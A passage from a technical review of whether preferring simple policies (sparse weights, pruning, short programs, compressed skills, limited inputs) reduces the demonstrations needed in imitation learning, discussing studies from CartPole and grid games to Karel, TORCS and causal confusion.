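where δ is now the allowed distance between the true and recovered directions, both scaled to length 1. For d = 500 and k = 5, the numerator is about 106. Allowing an error of 0.5, which is large, raises the count to about 3,400 before constants. Plan and Vershynin believe that the squared logarithm and the dependence on δ can both be improved. An earlier result needs only order k log d measurements for a fixed accuracy, about 31 before constants, but relies on a search that is generally considered intractable.

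Neither guarantee explains why 21 pairs were enough. The recorded states are also not independent random vectors. A good CartPole expert keeps the pole nearly upright, so many of its states are alike and their feature vectors point in similar directions. Lou and Zhao treat the feature matrix as approximately random and expect the correlation between these vectors to matter less as the number of features grows. They assume the isometry condition without testing it.

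But an imitator may not need the condition, because it can choose the right actions without recovering the right weights. Plan and Vershynin give an example in which every feature is either 1 or −1. The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) then always give scores of the same sign, so no number of measurements can distinguish them, and policies built from them would act identically. The difference would matter only if the features later took other values. If the first feature were 1 and the second −3, the scores would be 1 and −0.5, and the policies would choose different actions.

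Theory supports this distinction for ordinary linear regression. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) uses a standard guarantee for L1-constrained regression that limits prediction error whatever the distribution of the inputs. The guarantee still requires independent samples, and its error bound shrinks more slowly with added samples than it would if the inputs were well spread. Correlated states therefore interfere less with imitation under the original conditions than with finding the features the expert uses.

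### A comparison with and without the L1 term

In an earlier study, *Learning Policies for Markov Decision Processes from Data* (2017), Hanawal, Liu and colleagues made the comparison missing from the CartPole tests. They consider experts who choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a sparse weighted sum of features. The researchers fit the weights by logistic regression, with a limit on the L1 norm. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012) connects this kind of regression with noisy one-bit measurements.

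Hanawal and colleagues prove that the number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Increasing the features from 36 to 500 therefore raises this factor by only about 1.7. The number also grows polynomially with the number of relevant features, the size of their weights and the number of actions. If the fitted policy's log loss is within ε of the expert's, regret per step is at most

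√(2ε ln 2) · R_max · (1 + κ),

where R_max is the largest reward in one step and κ measures how strongly a change in the policy can alter the long-run frequency of each state. Because of the square root, halving this bound means reducing ε to a quarter.

In the experiment, a robot moves around a 13 × 13 grid in which four squares spread reward to the squares around them. The learner has 36 features, each based on distance from one square. Across 100 repetitions, the policy learned with the L1 limit earned more than the policy learned without it when there were few pairs to learn from. With many pairs, both did almost as well as the expert.

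This supports the claim that preferring sparsity can reduce the number of examples needed, since the features were the same in both cases. But the features were built from the same bell-shaped functions as the reward, which made a sparse solution likely. The pairs were also sampled independently, as the paper's theorem assumes, so the experiment did not test the effect of correlated states.

### Training sparse networks on little data

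Few later studies test whether sparsity reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The closest is *Sparse-Reg* (Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup, 2025), which trained networks on 5,000 to 100,000 recorded steps from simulated walking and running robots. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so 5,000 steps are about five full demonstrations.

The method estimates how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss, by multiplying the weight by its gradient. It keeps the most important weights, sets the rest to zero and trains what remains. During the first 200,000 training steps, it repeats the selection every 5,000 steps, so a removed weight can return.

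Behaviour cloning earned more reward with a sparse network than with a dense one on two robots, whether trained on 10,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. To find out why, Arnob and colleagues compared dense, L1-penalised and sparse networks trained on 50,000 steps. The dense network fitted its training data best, but its error on held-out data rose during training. The L1 penalty partly prevented this rise, and the sparse network had the lowest held-out error. Penalising weights evidently doesn't have the same effect as removing them. The L1 penalty also failed in a test on Silver and colleagues' grid games.

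The most detailed results come from offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. The table shows the average total reward for a running robot trained on data from an expert.

| Recorded steps | 99% of weights zero | 95% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 109 | 2,454 | −323 | −17 | −183 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 8,522 | 92 | −280 | −280 |
| 50,000 | 52 | 9,939 | 10,645 | 8,538 | 6,686 |
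| 100,000 | 544 | 10,574 | 11,117 | 10,988 | 10,728 |

The 95 per cent sparse network scored higher with 10,000 steps of data than the 20 per cent sparse network did with 50,000. The best level of sparsity fell as the data increased, in line with the minimum description length rule. With 100,000 steps, sparsity hardly mattered as long as it was not extreme. Results from small datasets varied widely; the score of 2,454 had a standard deviation of about 1,000.

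Smaller dense networks didn't work as well. With 5,000 steps, those with 64 and 128 units per layer scored 181 and −404, while the sparse 256-unit network scored about 2,455. The benefit therefore depends on which connections remain as well as how many. Part of it may also come from the long training, since the dense networks could easily overfit during a million updates on a small dataset. Stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap.

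The Occam bound cannot explain these gains, just as it could not explain Foster and colleagues' Walker2d results. Even at 95 per cent sparsity, a policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 3,600 nonzero weights, far too many for a short description.

Sparsity was less useful when the environment changed. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained imitators with an internal memory on recordings of expert play in Atari games and a simulated running task. They varied the sparsity and rank of the memory's weight matrix. A low-rank matrix is the product of two thin ones, so it takes fewer numbers to describe even if none of its entries is zero. For example, a 64 × 64 matrix of rank 4 needs 512 numbers instead of 4,096.

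In the game Seaquest, the imitators that did best in the original game had high rank and low sparsity. Those that did best on average across five changes to the game had low rank and low sparsity. High sparsity did not give the same robustness as low rank. However, Tumma and colleagues chose the zero weights at random before training, whereas Arnob and colleagues used the data to choose them.

### Pruning trained policies

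Other experiments train a large policy and then remove parts of it. They show how small a working policy can be, but generally not how few demonstrations would be enough to learn it.

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network, removed the smallest 20 per cent of its weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. Ten rounds of this leave about 11 per cent of the weights. In CartPole and several other control tasks, policies trained by behaviour cloning could lose more weights than policies trained by reinforcement learning before their scores fell. *RLx2* (2022) also reports that networks pruned in this way work well in behaviour cloning but not in reinforcement learning. One explanation is that behaviour cloning doesn't require exploration.

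Vischer and colleagues then shuffled the starting values of the remaining weights, which did little harm to most of the cloned policies. Shuffling the positions of those weights did much more harm. Much of the benefit of pruning therefore comes from which connections it keeps. Pruning also removed some irrelevant inputs entirely.

Researchers have recently pruned vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), pruning the language part of such models lowered success rates by 35 to 85 percentage points. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) reports 89.2 per cent success after cutting model size by 27 per cent, but 0.8 per cent after cutting it by 63 per cent.

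Retraining reverses much of the damage caused by removing weights. In *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), removing a random 20 per cent of the feed-forward part of one model's language network reduced success on one group of tasks from 84.7 to 12.2 per cent, and retraining raised it to 86.0 per cent. In *AutoPruner* (2026), a model retained 96.5 per cent success after losing 28 layers and retraining, but losing one more layer reduced this to 85.0 per cent.

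Many of the weights in these models are therefore unnecessary for the tested tasks after training, but a small network trained from the start might not learn as well from the same demonstrations. The choice of what to remove can matter more in a harder test. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions of a standard robot benchmark, the pruned models in the distillation study succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time when the researchers kept the parts that most influenced the robot's actions, and 50.1 per cent when they kept randomly chosen parts and retrained the model in the same way.

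A sparse imitator may also do badly because its expert isn't sparse. In *SD-DPC*, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026) built controllers from a few simple terms, such as products and sines of the state variables. They optimised one version directly for control performance, using a model of the system learned from data. They made the other by training a neural network as the expert and fitting the same terms to its actions. The imitating version had up to ten times the tracking error of the first and failed to keep clear of an obstacle. A good policy with those terms existed, but fitting them to the neural network's actions did not produce it. By contrast, *SINDy-RL* (2024) reports that sparse formulas fitted to a neural policy performed comparably to it and gave smoother control.

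## Experiments with short programs

With a sparse weight vector, the learner can only select from features a designer has written, but a programming language lets it build its own. The length of a program then measures its simplicity. Silver and colleagues tested this approach on grid-based games, in one of the few experiments that remove the preference for short programs while keeping the language the same.

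### Logical program policies

In these games, a state is a grid of cells, each with a value such as "empty" or "wall", and an action is a click on one cell. A policy consists of a rule h(s, a), which equals 1 if clicking cell a is acceptable in state s and 0 if it isn't. The agent clicks at random on one of the acceptable cells, or on any cell if none is acceptable.

The rule joins small programs with "and", "or" and "not". Each program answers a yes-or-no question about the grid, starting either at the clicked cell or at a cell with a given value. The language has five instructions. Two set the starting point, one checks a cell's value, one moves a fixed distance before checking, and one scans along a line to find which of two conditions it meets first. The scanning instruction lets a single program check whether a chess queen has a clear path on a board of any size.

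A probabilistic grammar generates the programs. Wherever there is a choice, such as whether to check the current cell or scan from it, the grammar gives each option a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability p(f) of a program f, and the prior probability of a policy with m programs is

P(π) ∝ p(f₁) · p(f₂) · … · p(f_m).

The length of a program f in bits is −log₂ p(f), so the length of a policy is the sum of the lengths of its programs. The table gives some lengths for a game in which a cell can contain a matchstick, be empty or be off the board.

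| Question | Bits |
|---|---|
| Is the clicked cell a matchstick? | 4.6 |
| Is the cell to its right empty? | 7.6 |
| Is the cell two places to its right empty? | 14.2 |

The last two questions use the same instructions, but under the grammar a distance of two is 100 times less probable than a distance of one. The prior therefore favours not only short programs but also questions about nearby cells. The preference for nearby cells reflects knowledge about grid games that the designers built into the code.

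The learner works as follows:

1. It treats each recorded click as a positive example and every other possible click in the same state as a negative one. A few of these negatives are wrong, because the expert sometimes had several good moves.
2. It generates programs one at a time, starting with the most probable.
3. After each new program, a decision-tree learner looks for a combination of the programs so far that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
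4. It turns the tree into a logical formula and scores the resulting policy by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the demonstrations.
5. It keeps the 25 policies with the best scores. To act, it averages their action probabilities, weighted by score, and takes the most probable action.

Step 3 makes the search practical. In the game Nim, more than 13 billion policies can be built from up to six programs of the necessary size. Silver and colleagues searched only over programs and let the tree learner combine them. They found a winning policy after generating fewer than 100 programs, which took about a second on a laptop. A search over complete policies had not found one after six hours.

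### A policy for Nim

In this version of Nim, two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns. Clicking on a matchstick removes it and all those above it, and whoever takes the last one wins. The columns start at different heights and the opponent plays perfectly, so a single mistake loses the game. The winning tactic is to level the columns on every turn.

Suppose the left column has five matchsticks and the right column has three. The agent should click on the fourth matchstick from the bottom on the left, which removes two. One way to pick out this cell is to ask three questions:

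- Is the clicked cell a matchstick?
- Is the cell to its right empty?
- Is the cell diagonally below it to the right something other than empty?

The answer to all three questions is yes only for the fourth cell on the left. The lower three have matchsticks beside them, and the fifth has an empty cell diagonally below it. Three mirror-image questions, joined to these by "or", cover the case where the right column is taller. The rule also finds the last move. Once the right column is gone, all three answers are yes for the bottom cell on the left, because the position diagonally below it is off the board and doesn't count as empty.

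The rule works for columns of any height, although the demonstrations show only a few heights. It consists of six programs, as does the policy that Silver and colleagues illustrate. Using the program lengths above, the rule takes about 40 bits, or about 50 if we also count the bits needed to place "not", "and" and "or". By the Occam bound, about 380 demonstrations are enough for a 50-bit rule to match the expert in 90 per cent of games with 95 per cent confidence, but in one example the learner needed two.

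The bound is so much larger partly because it treats a whole demonstration as one observation, even though each recorded click on a 20-row board also supplies 39 negative examples. The bound must also cover wrong policies that fail in only slightly more than one game in ten. Such policies are rare in Nim because any wrong move loses.

### Results in six games

| Game | What the expert does | Demonstrations in a successful example |
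|---|---|---|
| Nim | Levels the columns | 2 |
| Checkmate Tactic | Moves a queen between the two kings | 5 |
| Chase | Waits for a rabbit to reach a corner, walls it in and catches it | 4 |
| Stop the Fall | Stacks blocks so that a parachutist lands clear of fire | 3 |
| Reach for the Star | Builds stairs to a star and climbs them | 5 |
| Fence In | Builds a fence around a sheep | 1 |

Silver and colleagues trained on one to ten demonstrations of each game and tested on nine new boards. For each number of demonstrations they tried ten training sets. In all six games, the best set of five or fewer demonstrations was enough for a perfect score. A randomly chosen set might not do as well, so the result assumes a teacher who knows which demonstrations are useful.

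A standard convolutional network won every training game but generalised poorly to new boards. A fully convolutional network, which applies the same local computation to every cell, did better in four of the games but was still far behind. With many more demonstrations, both networks learned perfect policies for the two games tested, Nim and Checkmate Tactic. The fully convolutional network needed 100 demonstrations for Nim and 500 for Checkmate Tactic, and the standard one needed 1,000 and 5,000. Silver and colleagues take five as the number their own method needs, and conclude that it needs 20 to 1,000 times fewer demonstrations than the networks.

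A smaller network did not solve the problem. A single linear filter that takes only the clicked cell and its eight neighbours as input could not fit the demonstrations, except in Nim. It has far fewer weights than the other networks, but no setting of them gives the right policy.

The prior also caused errors when the learner assumed too much noise. In one test with Nim, the expert clicked at random 20 per cent of the time. If the learner assumed a high error rate, it chose a policy that was too simple and treated every action that didn't fit as a mistake. If it assumed no errors, it found no policy that fitted. A very small assumed error rate worked best, even though the true rate was much higher.

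A preliminary test used the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. From one demonstration of 500 frames, the learner found a policy that matched the expert's score over the first 500 frames in all ten test games. After that, the policy eventually dropped the ball, with an average score of 8.8, while the expert could keep playing for several thousand frames. Some of the success came from the researchers telling the learner which pixel values belonged to the ball and paddle.

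### How much the prior contributes

Silver and colleagues replaced the parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows the share of test boards won.

| Learner | Nim | Checkmate Tactic | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All policies equally probable | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
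| Prior that only counts programs | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neural network on the same programs | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| The same network with an L1 penalty | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the prior hurt performance in two of the six games, Checkmate Tactic and Chase. A prior that counts the programs in a policy but ignores their lengths did better in both games and worse in Stop the Fall. This prior gives the same weight to a question about the next cell as to one about a cell ten places away, so it can't rule out a far-fetched question that happens to fit.

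The neural networks received the outputs of the first 10,000 programs as inputs, so they had the benefit of the language. Without an L1 penalty, the network won every board in Nim but none in Chase or Stop the Fall. Adding the penalty made the network worse, perhaps because the penalty was too strong or because shrinking weights is a poor way to choose a few inputs out of 10,000.

The full method won all 54 boards (nine per game), the method without the prior won 47, and the network without the L1 penalty won 23. Most of the gain over the network therefore came from combining the programs in logical formulas, and the prior accounted for the last seven boards. These numbers are small, since the loss in Chase was two boards, as was the loss from counting programs in Stop the Fall, where using no prior gave a perfect score.

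The comparison probably understates the value of simplicity, because other preferences for simple policies remain. The decision-tree learner adds one question at a time, so it tends to use few of the available questions. If the search still generated programs in order of probability, complicated programs were also less likely to enter the policy. However, even the full method doesn't find the shortest policy. Given all 11 demonstrations of Nim, it chose a policy with 11 programs, although six are enough.

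The table gives one score per game instead of scores for different numbers of demonstrations. It shows that the prior can improve success on new boards, but not how many demonstrations it saves. A learner without the prior might need twice as many demonstrations to reach a perfect score in Checkmate Tactic, or a hundred times as many.

### Programs written by a language model

Silver's language suits grid games, and someone would have to design another for kitchens or traffic. A language model can instead write candidate policies in a general-purpose language such as Python. Jha, Huang and colleagues use this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) to predict what an observed agent will do next. They reason that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light before crossing.

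Their method, ROTE, prompts a language model with the agent's recorded states and actions to generate about 30 short programs that could have produced them. It then weights the programs by Bayes's rule. Each program predicts one action at each step, but ROTE gives every other action a small probability, so one mismatch doesn't eliminate the program. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly and predicts the next action from the weighted programs.

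The prior is the probability that the language model gives to the program's text. It is a product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, which are pieces of words and symbols, so it tends to fall as the program gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a program of 400 tokens is more than a billion times less probable than one of 200, although ROTE limits how small a program's probability can become. The prior also reflects what the model has learned from existing code, so it favors common ways of writing code over unusual ones of the same length.

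Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of agent. The first were ten scripted agents in a 10 × 10 grid with coloured blocks. They followed rules such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner, and produced 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. The second were ten people who acted out the same scripts from descriptions. The third were language-model agents that did chores in a simulated house. In the grid, the methods were given 20 steps and predicted the next ten actions. In the house, they predicted a single action.

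| Observed agents | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Inference of goals and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The table gives each method's accuracy with the most successful of three language models. Programs were still more accurate when the same coding model either predicted actions directly or wrote programs to predict them. It predicted 31 per cent of the scripted agents' actions and 11 per cent of the household agents' when asked directly, compared with 52 and 54 per cent through programs. Writing the behaviour as code therefore improved accuracy beyond what the model could achieve from its existing knowledge alone.

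Behaviour cloning was also significantly less accurate than ROTE for all three kinds of agent. For the scripted agents, the cloned network had trained on 900 trajectories from the same ten scripts, whereas ROTE was given only the first 20 steps of the trajectory it was predicting. ROTE therefore needed far fewer demonstrations, but its language model had already trained on huge amounts of text and code, probably including many grid worlds, while the cloned network started with no such knowledge.

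Twenty-five people made predictions that were about as accurate as ROTE's. They did better than ROTE on scripts with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and ROTE did better on some repetitive scripts. In another test, ROTE reused the programs it had inferred in one grid to predict the same agent in a different grid, without new observations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods.

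Shorter programs were associated with higher accuracy, which Jha and colleagues take as support for Occam's razor. But they compared averages across runs with different numbers of candidate programs, so the number of candidates could explain both the shorter programs and the higher accuracy. Agents that are easy to predict may also lead to shorter programs. Jha and colleagues did not repeat the test without the preference for concise code.

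They varied how strictly the programs had to be structured as finite-state machines, in which an agent switches between a few modes such as "search" and "carry". With the coding model, a strict structure did little harm for scripted agents but reduced accuracy for household agents from 54 to 44 per cent. With another language model, it raised accuracy from 44 to 51 per cent, though the margins of error were wide. The best amount of structure therefore depended on the model as well as the agent.

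### Skills that compress demonstrations

Demonstrations of different tasks often share parts, such as walking to an object and picking it up. A learner could store each shared part once, as a skill, and describe a demonstration as a sequence of skills. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that fitting the demonstrations doesn't determine where one skill ends and the next begins. A learner can fit them perfectly with a separate skill for every step or with one skill for each entire demonstration.

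They therefore choose the skills that make demonstrations cheap to describe, as long as the fit remains good. The cost of a demonstration in bits is

(average number of skills in it) × (average number of bits needed to name a skill).

Suppose that in each demonstration an agent collects three objects, each of one of ten types, in 16 steps. With one skill per type of object, describing a demonstration takes 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits. With one skill for each of five basic actions, it takes up to 16 × log₂ 5, or about 37 bits.

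This measure leaves out the length of the skills themselves. If the learner had a separate skill for each of the 1,000 possible sequences of three objects, naming one would also take about 10 bits, but the learner would have to store 1,000 complicated skills instead of ten simple ones. The limit on the number of skills can prevent this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise only part of the description length, and suggest that neural networks' tendency towards simple solutions may help with the rest.

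They trained on 2,000 demonstrations in which an agent collected three objects in a grid with walls. The learned boundaries between skills matched the moments when the agent picked up an object, with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed or extra boundaries. Two methods that only maximised the fit scored between 0.32 and 0.36, even though they reproduced the demonstrations well. Without a minimum length for skills, these two methods learned skills that lasted a single step.

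The skills then helped a new agent learn by trial and error. When the task was to collect five objects and the only reward came at the end, only the agent with compressed skills succeeded. With a reward for each object, one of the other methods also solved the task but needed more than eight times as much practice. Starting from a behaviour-cloned policy gave almost no benefit with five objects. The number of demonstrations stayed at 2,000, so the experiment shows that compressed skills reduced later practice but doesn't test whether compression reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

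Compression can fail if the penalty is too strong. In a simpler test with sequences of coloured frames, the method sometimes found a description that reproduced the frames inaccurately but had a lower loss than the correct one.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method collects recurring sequences of actions from the agents' successful attempts and adds a sequence to a shared dictionary if this shortens the combined description of the dictionary and the attempts. The agent then loses some reward for each dictionary entry needed to describe what it did. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved under this penalty with the percentage solved under a penalty on the number of steps.

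| Task | No penalty | Penalty on steps | Penalty on dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in new settings | 79.9 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Cooking from a recipe | 75.0 | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 68.5 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

Fewer steps were not always better. Some recipes called for cooking an ingredient that was already cooked, and cooking it again burned it. Agents with the penalty on steps often made this mistake, and burned food accounted for 74 per cent of their failures, compared with 21 per cent for agents without a penalty. The dictionary prevented most of these failures. In the household tasks, it outperformed the penalty on steps by only two scenes out of 134.

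The dictionary caused a different problem when easy tasks dominated it. Xu and colleagues normally kept a store of earlier successes, mostly of simple recipes. Without it, success on the hard recipes rose from 9.0 to 18.5 per cent. The store had made common behaviour shorter to describe, at the expense of the rarer behaviour that the hard recipes needed.

### Shortest program or learned ranking

Spreadsheet software that supports programming by example must also choose between programs. A user types a result such as "A. Turing" beside "Alan Turing", and the software writes a program to fill in the other rows. Many programs fit one example, including one that writes "A. Turing" in every row. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) train a ranking function on earlier tasks to pick the intended program, so that users need to give fewer examples.

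*Textual Features for Programming by Example* (2012) compares a learned ranking with a search that tries programs from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fits the example. Both use the same grammar and the same clues about which rules might be relevant. Learning reduced both timeouts and cases where the method chose a wrong program that also fit the example, but it reduced timeouts more.

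The smallest program was therefore a fairly good guess once the search had found it, and learning helped mainly by speeding up the search. The test favoured small programs in one respect, because the designers had written a language that could express every target program in the training set. A learned ranking can also act as a simplicity prior under a different encoding, one based partly on past tasks rather than entirely on the designer's choice of language.

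### Neural networks on equal terms

Several studies in reinforcement learning have reported that programs handle new situations better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the experiments in four such papers and found that the networks had often received different inputs than the programs did, or had learned to drive much faster.

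The racing experiments use the car simulator TORCS. The programs come from a method that trains a neural network to drive and then searches for a short program that imitates it. In the original experiments, the networks were faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs avoided crashing because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained new networks with half the original reward for forward speed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of networks that completed each new track.

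| Track | Programs | Original networks | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Most of the cautious networks that learned their training track could also drive on the new ones. But only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so this majority excludes the more than half that never learned their training track. All three programs completed every new track. The result shows that a network can generalise in this task, but not that it does so as reliably as a program.

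A policy's speed comes from the reward or the expert, and need not depend on whether the policy is a program or a network. Rajabpour and colleagues expect the programs would also fail on new tracks if a better search made them as fast as the networks. An imitator that copies a cautious driver might generalise well in either form.

The second comparison uses Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. The programs can check only a few conditions, such as whether the cell ahead is clear. One of the original networks received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network that received the results of the same checks as the programs, along with the robot's previous action. All the policies were trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids. The table shows average reward on 100 × 100 grids, where the maximum is 1.

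| Task | Programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Small network with the programs' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The small network matched the programs in two tasks and clearly beat them in two others. In the maze, an agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. But the limited view was not enough by itself, since a more complex network with an internal memory had the same view and scored no more than 0.37 on any of the large grids.

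These results count against the claim that programs are necessary, but not against preferring simple policies. The successful network was small and used few inputs, so it was simple by another measure. Similarly, a short program that tests one condition on one cell ignores the rest of the grid.

The same objection applies in part to Silver and colleagues, whose standard convolutional network took the whole board as input. Their ablation partly addresses it, because a network given the outputs of the same programs that the logical policies used still failed in most games. But that network received 10,000 outputs at once, while the learned policies used between 9 and 97 programs. A fairer test would give a small network only the outputs that matter, although someone would first have to identify them.

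In a parking task, where a car has to pull out of a space between two others, neither kind of policy did well when the gap was narrower than in training. Success fell from 26 to 16 per cent for programs and from 86 to 18 per cent for networks. The drop was smaller for programs, but they had not learned the training task as well. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

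Rajabpour and colleagues nevertheless defend programs because people can read and check them more easily than networks, and because a learner can build new programs from parts of old ones, which may reduce the data it needs. They also argue that researchers should test programs on problems that are hard for networks, such as those that require a stack or a queue, which store items for later use.

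As an example, they made a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works well. A language model wrote a program that uses a queue to explore the maze in order of distance from the start. The program solved every test maze, including those of 100 × 100 cells, while networks with an internal memory scored about 0.1 even at the training size of 20 × 20. But the program read a complete map of the walls, whereas the networks sensed only the cells around them. The comparison therefore has the same weakness the researchers had found in the Karel experiments, except that it now favors the program.

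## Experiments that limit what the policy can see

The small networks that did well in the Karel tests had only a few inputs, chosen by researchers. A learner that chooses its own inputs may rely on one that correlates with the expert's actions but doesn't cause them, a mistake known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that giving a learner more information can therefore make it perform worse.

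### The brake light

In their example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When the first network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the network never starts to brake.

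The light rule, like the lamp rule in the corridor, is probably shorter than the correct rule, so a learner that prefers short policies, or policies with few inputs, would tend to choose it. Unlike the lamp rule, which failed only in a new building, the light rule fails even on the original road, because the network now controls the brake.

This is consistent with the Occam bound, which holds even when the learner's own mistakes lead it to new states, because the bound counts a demonstration as wrong if any step in it is wrong. Suppose the light comes on one step after the driver brakes, and each demonstration has 200 steps and one switch from driving to braking. The light rule then matches 99.5 per cent of the pairs but gets every demonstration wrong, so a learner that requires a perfect fit would reject it after one demonstration. The bound doesn't apply if the light comes on in the same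 recorded frame as the braking, because the input then already contains the action, and a policy can't see the result of an action before choosing it.

A learner that treats some mismatches as noise needs more evidence. Encoding the actions takes about 9 bits per demonstration with the delayed light rule and almost none with a rule that predicts every action. If the correct rule is 1,000 bits longer than the light rule, minimum description length selects the light rule until there are about 110 demonstrations.

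### More information, less reward

De Haan and colleagues compared two imitators on each of five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games. One imitator also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or, in the Atari games, as a symbol on the screen. The other saw random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

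The imitator approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew if it couldn't see the previous action. An imitator that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Both had almost no error on held-out pairs, and in Pong the imitator that saw the previous action had the lower held-out loss. Testing on more recordings from the expert doesn't reveal that this imitator earns less reward when it acts.

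De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shares with the expert's action. One true cause shares 0.71 bits, the previous action 0.65, and the other true cause 0.38. A learner that judged each input separately and kept the two most informative would keep the previous action and drop a true cause.

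Their remedy starts by training one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. At each training step, a random mask of zeros and ones blanks out some inputs, and the network receives both the mask and the remaining inputs. Fixing the mask then selects one policy out of 2^n, where n is the number of inputs. The learner can choose among these policies by running some of them and recording the total reward of each episode, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most. A linear fit estimates how much each input helps, so the learner doesn't have to try every mask.

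The method used rewards to find the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. Adversarial imitation, which also learns by acting in the environment, matched this result on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. Expert queries also worked in both tasks, and the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger, a standard algorithm that queries the expert about states the imitator reaches. In the Atari games, only the reward-based search worked.

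A variant of the method first learned which masks fitted the demonstrations, using a prior intended to favour fewer causes. This gave it a head start in MountainCar but made little or no difference in Hopper. The variant differed from the original method in more than its prior, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. When a small set of wrong inputs fits the demonstrations about as well as the right ones, a preference for fewer inputs can't identify the right ones, but a reward or an answer from the expert can.

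### Copying the previous action

An imitator can make the same mistake without a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that many cases of causal confusion come from policies that repeat the expert's previous action. This is likely when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can work out the last action from recent observations, for example by comparing two camera frames. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) cites six studies in which imitators given past observations did worse than those given only the present one.

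Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The imitator's prediction error was about 38 times lower than the expert's for a humanoid and three times lower for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. A walking robot fell because it kept one knee straight when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving. Saanum and colleagues found that a preference for compressible actions can help an agent that learns from rewards, but these imitators' actions were too regular.

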